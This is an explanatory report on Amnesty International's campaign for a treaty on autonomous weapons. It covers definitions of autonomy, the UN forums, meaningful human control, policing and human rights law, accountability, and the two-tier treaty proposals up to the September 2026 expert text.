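# Amnesty International's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems

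## Amnesty, the Stop Killer Robots coalition and the weapons at issue

Amnesty International, a human rights organisation based in London, has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. It wants states to adopt binding rules that keep force under meaningful human control, so that a person decides on a use of force and can answer for it. States ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate.

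### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have never agreed on a legal definition, but most working definitions are similar. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines these systems as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and adds that the user therefore probably does not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Human Rights Watch (2025) explains that software identifies a target from sensor data, such as camera images, radar signatures and heat shapes, and the weapon then fires without waiting for anyone's approval.

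Suppose an army wants to destroy the trucks that supply an enemy position along ten kilometres of road. With a remotely piloted drone, an operator watches the video feed, picks out a truck and fires. The drone may hold its own height and course, but a person chooses each truck at the time of the attack. The army might instead use software that sifts surveillance images and gives an officer a list of probable supply trucks. The officer approves some of them and sends aircraft. The software influences the decision, perhaps heavily, but does not release a weapon. With an autonomous drone, a commander launches it with instructions to search the road for two hours and attack anything whose outline and heat match those of a military truck. The commander chooses the road, the hours and the type of target, but nobody chooses the individual truck or checks it before the drone strikes, even if it is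 a farmer's lorry that happens to match.

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations through which Amnesty does much of this work, makes the same distinction. Its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as a place where armies now deploy autonomous weapons. It lists American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza separately from Ukraine, as cases in which reports have linked military AI "more broadly" to serious harm to civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover a system that only recommends targets, even if its recommendations lead to serious harm.

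A machine can also be highly autonomous in ways that do not matter for the definition. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), its main early briefing on the subject, catalogues robotic weapons then on the market, including the Guardium, an Israeli ground vehicle that could drive programmed patrols along a border and react by itself to unexpected events. A person operated its guns remotely, so Amnesty classed it as semi-autonomous, while predicting that full autonomy for such machines was only a matter of time. By 2018 Amnesty was asking for human control over a weapon's "critical functions", which do not include navigation. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* lists them as the identification, selection and engagement of targets.

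In 2015, Amnesty took "autonomous" to mean capable of selecting targets and triggering an attack without effective or meaningful human control "that can ensure the lawful use of force". The ICRC's definition describes only what the machine does, whereas Amnesty's also depends on whether people control it well enough. Under Amnesty's definition, a weapon that picks its own targets within tight and adequate limits might not count as autonomous, and a ban on autonomous weapons comes close to a ban on whatever people cannot use lawfully. The ICRC's definition is more useful for arguing about which weapons to prohibit because it leaves open whether human control is adequate.

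Forces have probably begun using autonomous weapons, but the scale of that use is much less certain. In 2014 Amnesty International told the UN Human Rights Council that no one had yet deployed fully autonomous systems in armed conflict. By November 2026 one of its programme directors was calling autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat" (Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, 2026). The ICRC also describes them as already here and spreading fast. Activists told ABC News, however, that forces had used drones able to strike independently in some select instances but had not rolled them out widely. Much of this testimony comes from organisations that want a treaty, and a drone strike can look the same from the ground whether or not a person picked the target.

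### Why Amnesty drops the word "lethal"

The usual name for these weapons in the UN talks is "lethal autonomous weapons systems". States adopted it in November 2013, when they accepted a French proposal to begin discussions. Amnesty prefers "autonomous weapons systems" because, according to its 2015 briefing, such weapons can be designed to have lethal or less-lethal effects, and police as well as soldiers may use them.

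Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, rubber bullets and electric-shock darts, are not meant to kill but can. Amnesty had found several companies fitting them to robots. The Spanish firm TechnoRobot advertised its RiotBot as the world's first robot built specifically for riot control, and showed it carrying launchers for pepper projectiles. A county sheriff's office in Texas had unveiled a ShadowHawk, a small unmanned helicopter that could reportedly carry a Taser, a shotgun or a grenade launcher, although the office planned at first to use it only for surveillance. People still made the firing decisions in the systems Amnesty listed. Three years later, Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty told Computer Weekly that Israel had used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza.

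Amnesty wants the treaty to cover more than "lethal" systems. Otherwise, a government could argue that the treaty does not apply to a machine that picks out demonstrators by itself and fires rubber bullets at them. Amnesty's terminology took a little while to settle. A photo caption in Amnesty International's *Stopping the killer robots before its too late* (2014) gives the campaign's aim as curbing "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the article already describes a scenario in which robots fire tear gas at a protest.

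### The law of war and the law of human rights

International humanitarian law governs the conduct of all sides in an armed conflict. They may attack enemy fighters and military objectives, but not civilians, and they may not carry out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat.

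International human rights law protects people's rights against states, in peace and in war, and it governs policing. Its rules on force are much stricter than those for soldiers in combat. Police may use force only when strictly necessary, and firearms only against a grave threat of death or serious injury, when milder means would not be enough. A police officer who shot a suspect the way a soldier shoots an enemy would in most cases be breaking the law.

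Both humanitarian law and human rights law apply in an armed conflict. The right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues during war, but humanitarian law generally determines which killings are arbitrary, so it is the main law governing battle. The ban on torture applies everywhere and at all times. Police who break up a demonstration in the same country, even in the same week as a battle, must follow human rights law. Amnesty International pointed out in 2015 that war and policing also overlap, since governments send soldiers to do police work and weapons made for war are used in law enforcement.

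The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty that covers only war, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It excludes "situations of internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". States widened the convention in 2001 to include civil wars but kept that exclusion. Amnesty therefore asked in 2015 for parallel work in the Human Rights Council, and for an informal group within the CCW to look at human rights. But the text that states' experts finished in September 2026 narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone, leaving out human rights law, to which Amnesty had given most attention. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes this and several other changes to pressure from certain states, including Russia and the United States.

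### The coalition and Amnesty's part in it

A group of non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched* records the campaign's first demand, a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition, which has since shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots, now wants a treaty that prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach.

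The coalition has also grown. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* gives a membership of more than 300 organisations and academic partners in over 75 countries, up from just over 180 in 65 countries in an older text by the campaign. A small staff under executive director Nicole van Rooijen runs the campaign from day to day, and a steering committee of twelve member organisations takes the main decisions. The committee includes disarmament specialists such as Mines Action Canada and Article 36, the British group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Its other members include the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which brings in roboticists and other technical experts; Privacy International, which works on surveillance; Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist association; and organisations from Latin America, Nigeria and Egypt.

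Amnesty co-founded the coalition and sits on its committee, but has never run it. Human Rights Watch ran it from 2012 to 2021. Human Rights Watch also had a longer record in banning weapons, having worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions and on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Amnesty's best-known success in the field was the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international arms sales. In 2015 Amnesty described the two organisations' work as complementary. It said that Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and others had concentrated on the battlefield, and that Amnesty would take up policing. Their work still overlapped, since Human Rights Watch had published a report on killer robots and human rights in 2014, but policing has remained Amnesty's most distinctive contribution.

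Stop Killer Robots lists three groups within Amnesty that work on the campaign. Two are part of the International Secretariat, Amnesty's central staff: the team on arms control, security trade and human rights, and Amnesty Tech, the technology programme. The third is Amnesty's national sections. Abdul Rahim's career shows an overlap between the first two. She appears as an arms control campaigner in Amnesty International's *UN: Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015), and three years later as an adviser on artificial intelligence and human rights.

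Amnesty's national sections address their own publics and governments. Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots* announced "Escape the Scan", a social media filter that Amnesty and the coalition displayed at a shopping centre in east London a month before a round of UN talks. Amnesty International Australia invited supporters to a briefing and urged them to press the Australian government, which had opposed a treaty, to change its position.

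### The two UN forums

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties. The convention sets general terms, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Campaigners like to cite one of these protocols, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because it took effect before any army had fielded the weapon. A protocol legally binds only the states that formally accept it.

A protocol on autonomous weapons would require several stages. States first discuss the subject, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of government delegations. The GGE can draft possible elements of a treaty, as it did in the text of September 2026, but it cannot make them law. The parties must then adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start negotiations, at an annual meeting or a review conference. After that they negotiate and adopt the text,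 and each government decides whether to join.

The parties take these decisions by consensus, so any one of them can stop the process at any stage. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules in November 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the supporters could not outvote them. Defenders of the consensus rule argue, with some force, that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons that none of them joined would not cover most of the relevant arsenals.

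The UN General Assembly's 193 members decide by vote, normally by simple majority and on important questions by two thirds. Its resolutions do not oblige states to do anything about their weapons, but they can open a negotiation, invite every state to it and let the participants settle disputes by voting. Amnesty knows this route from the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty in March 2013 at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, and within days more than 150 states had voted to adopt it. However, this route cannot make states join a treaty. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

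The UN General Assembly also appeals to a human rights organisation because it includes the states outside the CCW and is not limited to armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots (2024) welcomed an Assembly resolution that set up informal talks in New York, because the talks would include those states and make room for ethical and human rights concerns. But it complained that a few states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons, had worked to keep a negotiating mandate out of the resolution. A majority can pass a mandate despite such objections, but only if enough governments are willing to vote against the powers that object.

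Campaigners had been looking for alternatives to the CCW for some time. In 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that a treaty needed "a more appropriate forum for negotiations", as Common Dreams (2022) reported. After an earlier round of CCW talks failed, Verity Coyle, a senior adviser at Amnesty, said in an Amnesty International UK statement that the convention had again proved unable to make meaningful progress and that committed states should now take the lead.

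## Why Amnesty says force needs meaningful human control

Amnesty's case against autonomous weapons is mainly legal. It presented the case briefly to the UN Human Rights Council in May 2014 (Amnesty International, 2014) and at length in its briefing the following year. The law permits force only after certain judgements about people and circumstances. Amnesty holds that a machine cannot make those judgements, refuse an unlawful order or be held accountable for a death. It concludes that a person must keep meaningful control over any use of force, and that states should ban weapons that operate without that control.

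### The judgements that the law requires

In war, the rules that protect civilians require an attacker to judge who is a fighter, what precautions to take and how much harm is excessive. Amnesty wrote only a few lines about this in 2014. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that fighters in modern wars may wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge people's intentions from how they behave.

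Police have to make more of these judgements, because the law expects them to avoid force altogether if they can. According to Amnesty International's 2015 briefing, a machine doing an armed officer's job would have to work out how imminent a threat was and who posed it, decide whether force was necessary, try other means first, and then choose the least harmful option likely to work. Amnesty argued that people cannot negotiate with a robot or signal surrender to it, so an encounter that an officer could have calmed may end in a killing. Human Rights Watch adds that a person facing an armed machine may show fear or anxiety, which the machine may classify as a threat.

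Amnesty relied on expert opinion, not tests of actual systems, as evidence that machines cannot do these things. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that robots deal well with quantities but have limited ability to make qualitative assessments. The same year, computing experts from 37 countries, citing a lack of clear scientific evidence, questioned whether robot weapons could meet the legal requirements for using force. Amnesty was less consistent. In one briefing it called lawful use by an uncontrolled machine "very unlikely", "virtually inconceivable" and "not possible", though only the last of these would justify a permanent ban by itself.

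The point about orders applies even to a machine that works as its owners intend. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), the main international standard for police, protect an officer who refuses an order to use unlawful force (Principle 25). Under Principle 26, obedience is no defence for officers who knew that an order leading to death or serious injury was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. Amnesty quotes Heyns as saying that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups d'état", which could make them attractive to a government that distrusts its own police. Designers could program a weapon to reject some orders, such as an attack on a marked hospital. But whoever controls the software could remove that restriction, perhaps more easily than a government could persuade a whole police force to shoot.

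### What "meaningful" adds to "human control"

Article 36's *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) shows why campaigners wanted the word "meaningful". A British defence minister had just told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system could apply the rules of war. The two positions are compatible if "human control" means only that somebody set the limits of the mission, which is true of every weapon.

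Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why something has been flagged as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

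Amnesty was already using a version of the phrase, "meaningful and effective human control", in its 2014 statement. In its 2015 briefing, Amnesty credits Article 36 in a footnote and acknowledges that the phrase has no agreed or legal definition, but does not define it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) finds no single originator for the concept, which developed through the debates on autonomous weapons. The wording does have a single originator, but other people have adopted it and used it in different ways, as Moyes (2016) points out in *Key elements of meaningful human control*.

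For an operator, meaningful human control requires knowledge, time and the power to stop an attack. The officer who approves strikes on supply trucks from a computer's list, for example, needs to know why the software picked a particular truck, what else is on that stretch of road and what the strike would do. The officer also needs time to think about the answers and a working way to reject the target or call off the attack. If the list has forty trucks and the officer has ten minutes, each truck gets fifteen seconds. The officer will probably start approving them by habit, so that the software in effect chooses the targets even though a person formally authorises every strike.

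Roff and Moyes (2016) hold in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. This problem may be common in military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful.

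The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have defined meaningful human control more exactly, and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats their definition as the standard account. It requires that a system track the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change, and that its outcomes be traceable to a person who understood what it could do. When an officer approves targets by reflex, both conditions can fail, because the software may respond to a truck's outline regardless of any reasons to spare it, and the officer may not understand how the software works.

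### A tear gas drone over a protest

Suppose police send an autonomous drone over a square where two thousand people are protesting. The drone is programmed to release tear gas if it detects violence. When a few people in one corner begin throwing bottles, the software detects this and a loudspeaker plays a warning. A minute later, the drone drops gas canisters on that corner without any officer approving the release.

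Principle 3 of the Basic Principles calls for careful evaluation of less-lethal weapons, to protect uninvolved people, and careful control of their use. Police could test the drone in advance, but they have given up much of the control over its use. Principle 4 allows force only when other means are ineffective or hold no promise of success. The recorded warning is one of those other means, but an officer might instead have asked the organisers to calm the bottle-throwers, or sent colleagues in to arrest them.

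Principle 5 requires restraint, proportion and medical help as early as possible. Amnesty lists medical help among the duties a machine would be very unlikely to perform. But this duty falls on the police whether they use a truncheon or a machine, and they could meet it by stationing ambulance crews near the square. This part of Amnesty's argument therefore works only against machines that replace officers altogether.

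Principle 9, which Amnesty quotes in full, governs firearms, so it does not apply to tear gas but would apply if the drone carried a shotgun. (The 2014 statement cites it as Principle 10, which is about warnings.) The Basic Principles also contain rules for crowds, which Amnesty used in neither text. Under Principle 13, police dispersing an unlawful but non-violent assembly must avoid force or keep it to a minimum. Principle 14 covers the use of firearms at violent assemblies. The drone's software would therefore have to determine whether the crowd below was violent. As Human Rights Watch notes, peaceful demonstrators may wear helmets or gas masks and carry mock weapons, and their assembly does not become violent if other people attack them.

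Amnesty International set more detailed conditions in a March 2019 submission to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. It said police may use tear gas only to disperse people, only after more targeted means have failed to contain the violence, and never where people cannot leave. They must never fire canisters directly at a person. A drone could probably check some of this better than an officer in the crowd, since its cameras can show from above whether the exits are clear. But they can't show whether more targeted means have failed, because that depends on what the police have tried and what else they could try.

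The UN Human Rights Committee came close to Amnesty's position in its General Comment No. 37 (2020), which says states must never police assemblies with fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The wording it provisionally adopted in November 2019 covered "lethal or less-lethal force", according to its *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019). The final text names only lethal force, so it does not expressly rule out an autonomous tear gas drone. Police would still have to use the gas only as a last resort, give a verbal warning and allow people enough opportunity to disperse.

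Amnesty's 2019 submission accepts semi-autonomous systems at assemblies if police can ensure that their use stays lawful throughout and an individual can be personally accountable for every decision. An officer who watched the assembly on a video link, talked to colleagues on the ground and personally released gas might meet those conditions.

### Who answers for a death

Suppose people run from the gas and a woman dies in the crush. Principle 22 requires a detailed report to the authorities, and Principle 23 gives her dependants access to an independent process. The investigators look for a person to hold responsible because nobody can prosecute the drone.

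They would probably begin with the commander who launched it. Principle 24 makes superiors responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officials under their command were using unlawful force and they did not do everything in their power to stop it, but a drone is not an official. Amnesty adds that no commander could reasonably foresee how an autonomous weapon would react in every situation, or prevent its unlawful acts without effective oversight. This argument excuses commanders too readily, because someone who launches a weapon over a crowd without knowing how it will behave may be reckless for that reason alone. The case is harder if tests gave the commander good grounds to trust the drone and it failed anyway.

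The programmer may have written one part of the code years earlier, and did not choose the square. The manufacturer sold a product that passed the police's tests. Human Rights Watch argues that legal obstacles make it hard to hold programmers and developers liable in civil law, and that it would be difficult to convict operators for the unpredictable acts of a machine they cannot understand.

The state is easier to hold responsible, because international law makes it answerable for its police. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a similar solution for war, which she calls "war torts". According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, she argues that autonomous weapons need a regime of state responsibility because no individual acts with the required intent. A state can compensate the woman's family, so Amnesty goes too far when it concludes that autonomous weapons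 would make accountability "impossible". But compensation does not punish anyone, and human rights law also requires states to bring perpetrators to justice.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is unethical to deploy a weapon if no human can justly be held responsible for the people it kills, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). States in the CCW have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records, but their statement does not identify which person is accountable.

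Amnesty's research on American drone strikes in Pakistan complicates its argument. People controlled the drones, yet Amnesty found that the United States had not opened the investigations Amnesty had called for into the killings it documented. Amnesty reasons that autonomy would distance people further from killings, which is plausible. But the strikes also show that clear human responsibility does little for victims if a government refuses to investigate.

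A human operator can make matters worse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator nearest the system takes the blame for the wider system's failures, especially when human approval is a rubber stamp. If the police gave an officer two seconds to veto each release of gas, the officer could be blamed for the woman's death but could hardly have prevented it.

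### Whether machines could do better

Soldiers and police sometimes kill out of fear, anger or revenge, motives that machines do not have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the argument that autonomous weapons could be more precise and consistent than people, and that restricting them would be ethically problematic if they killed fewer innocents. Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act from fear or anger, but replies that they would also lack compassion and the inhibition against killing that restrains many soldiers. Neither side can show which effect would be larger.

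Amnesty has a better reply, which it mentions only in passing. Police and armies can use the same sensors and software to inform a person who still decides, so it is wrong to compare autonomous weapons with a frightened officer who has no such help. In 2015 Amnesty found it unclear which needs only an autonomous weapon could meet. This point is strong for policing but weaker for war. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists among the special problems of defence that autonomous systems may act without communications, or faster than a commander can intervene. Those abilities are also reasons for an army facing radio jamming or a missile attack to want such systems.

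Autonomous weapons might not reduce deaths even if they made fewer mistakes in each attack. Amnesty warned that they would lower the threshold for using force, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops.

Some of Amnesty's claims about machines look weaker now than when it made them. In 2015 it described persuasion and negotiation as inherently human skills that nobody could automate. AI systems can now hold long, fluent conversations, so a drone that talks to demonstrators is no longer far-fetched, although calming an angry crowd is much harder. In 2025 Human Rights Watch still saw little prospect of a weapon that could defuse a standoff the way a person could. Human Rights Watch also cites a 2018 test of three commercial systems that identify gender from faces. The error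 rate for light-skinned men was never above 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women it exceeded 34 per cent in two of the systems. Developers can reduce these error rates, so if a ban rested only on failures of this kind, the case for it would weaken as the technology improved.

Amnesty tries to guard against this by putting the burden of proof on states that want the weapons. In 2014 it asked them to show "beyond reasonable doubt" that each specific use could be fully lawful, and it repeated the demand in 2015 without that phrase. The rule is sensible under uncertainty, but it implies that a state might one day pass the test. Amnesty also argues that questions of ethics and accountability would remain even if engineers solved every technical problem.

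In 2013, Article 36 went further and argued that the Ministry of Defence was wrong to treat proportionality as a problem that software might solve, because no formula determines how many civilian deaths are excessive. In its view, the rules require people to make a moral judgement, and they have force because people who could break them choose to comply. A machine that matched the best officer's decisions every time would therefore still not be applying the law. This is a claim about the nature of law, so better technology cannot disprove it, but a government that cares only about results has little reason to accept it.

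Accountability depends on technology more than Amnesty acknowledges. If drones became more predictable, commanders could foresee what they would do, and courts could more easily hold the commanders responsible, even though no advance in engineering would make it possible to punish a drone itself.

### Dignity

The dignity argument concerns how a person is killed, and Human Rights Watch argues that it would apply even to weapons that made no errors. In the group's view, respect for human worth requires whoever takes a life to understand its value and the significance of its loss. A machine that matches sensor data to a target profile cannot understand either. Amnesty gave dignity only a few lines in 2015, and part of its legal support is weak. It quoted Article 10 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects people in detention, not people in a street or on a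 battlefield. The preambles of the covenant and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Amnesty also mentioned, are a better basis because they treat dignity as the foundation of all human rights.

An artillery shell cannot value human life either, and a soldier who fires in hatred hardly respects the victim. Heyns answered that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost. But a commander who sends a drone to attack trucks along a road has also made a decision, about a kind of target rather than a particular truck. People who agree on everything the weapon does can still disagree about whether that decision is enough. Those who judge by outcomes will also ask how many additional deaths would be acceptable to keep the decision human. Human Rights Watch does not give a number, because it holds that good results cannot make up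 for the wrong of leaving the decision to a machine.

The argument is also less useful for policing, Amnesty's particular focus, because it is mostly about killing. It is not obvious that tear gas from a machine offends a crowd's dignity much more than tear gas from an officer. Amnesty's case against less-lethal weapons therefore has to rely mainly on its claims about judgement and accountability.

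### An undefined standard and fallible supervisors

Critics who find "meaningful human control" too vague can cite Article 36, the group that coined the term. Its paper *Evaluating human control* calls the term a "placeholder", and its *Human control and autonomous weapons* says the group left the particulars open to encourage discussion and agreement. The group was also willing to accept "sufficient" or "appropriate" in place of "meaningful", according to its *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems*. United States policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, yet the United States opposes binding rules. Governments can therefore agree on such words without agreeing about any particular weapon. Defenders of the term can answer that proportionality is just as open-ended and that armies still apply it.

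Part of the disagreement is about where control must lie. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* contrasts Roff and Moyes, who look for deliberate judgement over each engagement, with Merel Ekelhof, who finds control spread across the whole targeting cycle. On Ekelhof's approach, the operation with the drone that searches a road for supply trucks might count as controlled if planners had studied the road carefully and kept civilian traffic off it. It would probably fail a test of each engagement, because nobody considers the individual truck. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets, but not that a machine can carry out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought.

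*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) rejects the standard of meaningful human control from a military perspective. It argues that pursuing autonomous systems and then limiting them to satisfy a control requirement is paradoxical, and proposes speaking of human command instead. Limiting these systems is Amnesty's purpose, so its position isn't paradoxical. But the limit does have a drawback, because an operator who stops to think gives the enemy time.

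The people who supervise machines also make mistakes, and Amnesty was already worried in 2015 that operators had too little control over semi-autonomous weapons. Their mistakes are a good reason to regulate how much information and time they get, and how many targets they handle at once. Removing them would leave the machine's errors uncorrected. A treaty that required only that a person approve each strike would still allow an officer to approve strikes on forty trucks in ten minutes.

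## What Amnesty wants the treaty to say

Amnesty first asked for a complete ban on autonomous weapons. By 2023 it was backing a treaty that would prohibit some of them and regulate the rest. The text that government experts adopted in September 2026 has the same general structure but leaves out much of what Amnesty wants.

### From a full ban to prohibitions and regulations

In 2014 Amnesty International supported a prohibition on developing, transferring, deploying and using autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones that could still cause death or serious injury. It urged unconvinced governments to adopt a moratorium. The year before, Heyns had proposed a moratorium on lethal robots only, to last until states agreed on an international framework. Amnesty wanted it to cover robots armed with tear gas or rubber bullets as well.

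Amnesty International repeated both demands in 2015 and added a fallback in case states did not ban the weapons. Any state that wanted such a weapon would first need an independent expert body to test it against human rights treaties and policing standards, and would have to show that each use could be lawful. If Amnesty was right that machines could not police lawfully, the fallback would have had much the same effect on police forces as a ban.

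It is unclear whether Amnesty has publicly explained its move to prohibitions and regulations. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the meaning of "autonomous" has also shifted. Amnesty's 2015 definition left out adequately controlled weapons, so the ban it called for never covered them. Under the broader definition that the coalition and the ICRC now use, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is also autonomous. A complete ban under that definition would take away defences that navies have relied on for decades, and Amnesty's arguments about crowds, surrender and the right to life hardly apply to shooting down a missile.

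The newer demand is weaker in one respect. In its April 2025 policy brief, Stop Killer Robots does not ask for a moratorium or for advance proof that each use is lawful. Either measure would have kept weapons out of service while states negotiated.

### The rules of the two-tier approach

Amnesty helps set the coalition's policy through the steering committee. The 2025 brief asks states to ban any system that does not allow meaningful human control. For the coalition, this means that operators must understand the system and how it interacts with its surroundings, and must limit the time, area and types of target enough for the weapon to do what they lawfully intend. A drone whose software kept learning in flight, and might start treating new kinds of vehicle as targets, would probably fail this test.

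The ICRC would instead ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable. The two rules would often ban the same weapons, but a drone that patrolled a province for a month and that nobody could recall might behave predictably and still be outside meaningful human control.

The coalition also wants a ban on systems that target people, whether they fire at any human shape, look for members of a group or search for one person's face. It argues that such weapons endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that they reduce people to data points. It says that fencing and marking an area would not fully solve these problems. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a similar ban on weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The 1997 treaty against landmines defines an anti-personnel mine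 in almost the same words.

This ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so it would not cover a munition whose target profile represents a tank, even though the munition will kill the crew. Critics could call the distinction arbitrary, since a tank crew can surrender just as infantry can. It is easier to defend as a judgement about risk, because a tank is almost always military, while the same human outline may belong to a rifleman, a medic or a farmer.

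All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but states would have to keep them under control. The coalition's brief mentions understanding the system and limiting where and how long it operates. The ICRC's longer list also includes limits on the scale of use and on the situations in which forces may use the weapon. The ICRC would also allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships, and not on things that become targets only through their use. Its example is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but has gone back to civilian use by the time of the strike.

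The coalition's brief contains no such limit, so the ICRC is stricter on vehicles. Amnesty's early demands were broader than the ICRC's in that they directly covered policing and less-lethal weapons, whereas the ICRC is mainly concerned with war.

### Sorting three weapons

A gun on a warship that fires automatically at incoming missiles would be legal under the coalition's rules and the ICRC's. It attacks objects that are military by nature, over a small area of sea, and the crew can switch it off. The crew would still need to know whether the gun could mistake an airliner for a missile, and would have to restrict its use near civilian air routes.

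A loitering munition is harder to classify. It is a small drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. If it searched for tanks along a short stretch of front for half an hour, it would probably be legal under both sets of rules. If it searched a road for supply trucks, it might satisfy the coalition as long as planners had kept civilians away, but the ICRC's limit would rule it out if its target profile also fitted civilian lorries, which are legitimate targets only while an army uses them. If it searched a whole province for two days, the coalition would have good reason to say that nobody controlled it.

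The hardware could be identical in all these cases. Stop Killer Robots explains that an autonomous weapon is any system set to work in this way, not a class of weapon like landmines. Much of the treaty would therefore regulate how systems are used, and a government could not comply simply by scrapping certain models.

The coalition and the ICRC would both ban a drone that finds people by their heat and outline, even if tests showed that it recognised enemy soldiers more reliably than a human pilot. Amnesty's position on less-lethal weapons would extend the ban to the same drone loaded with rubber bullets. If an officer chose each person and fired, however, the drone would not be autonomous, and only the ordinary rules on the use of force would apply.

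### Policing and the scope of the CCW

The CCW's exclusion of riots, in Article 1(2), also applies to the convention's protocols. A protocol could therefore ban the people-hunting drone on a battlefield but have no effect when police flew it over a demonstration. The parties could drop the exclusion from a new protocol, because the 2001 amendment that added civil wars also lets them change the scope of later protocols, but they would have to agree by consensus. In the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, a phrase limiting the definition to the CCW's scope is in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording.

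Rules written for war can also be unsuitable for policing. Amnesty points out that armies may not use tear gas in armed conflict, but police may lawfully use it in some circumstances. A reviewer who considered only the law of war would reject a tear gas drone for the battlefield without assessing whether police could use it safely in a crowded square.

A CCW protocol could still protect demonstrators indirectly if it stopped companies from developing or selling certain weapons, because police would then be unable to buy them. The ICRC argues similarly for a ban on systems that target people, warning that once developers have produced them for war, police may start to use them, probably in breach of human rights law. Rules on development and transfer, which Amnesty has wanted since 2014, therefore matter to its policing campaign even in a treaty about war.

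### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The GGE adopted its "set of elements" by consensus after three years of work. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons systems, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and contain prohibitions and regulations. They also require control and human judgement, and set out measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. France told the meeting that the elements confirmed the two-tier approach.

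The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. On the last day of the experts' session, In den Bosch explained that officers might themselves identify a particular formation as the target, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone sent against one column of trucks that officers have picked out may therefore fall outside the definition, while one sent to look for military trucks falls inside it because the drone selects which trucks to attack.

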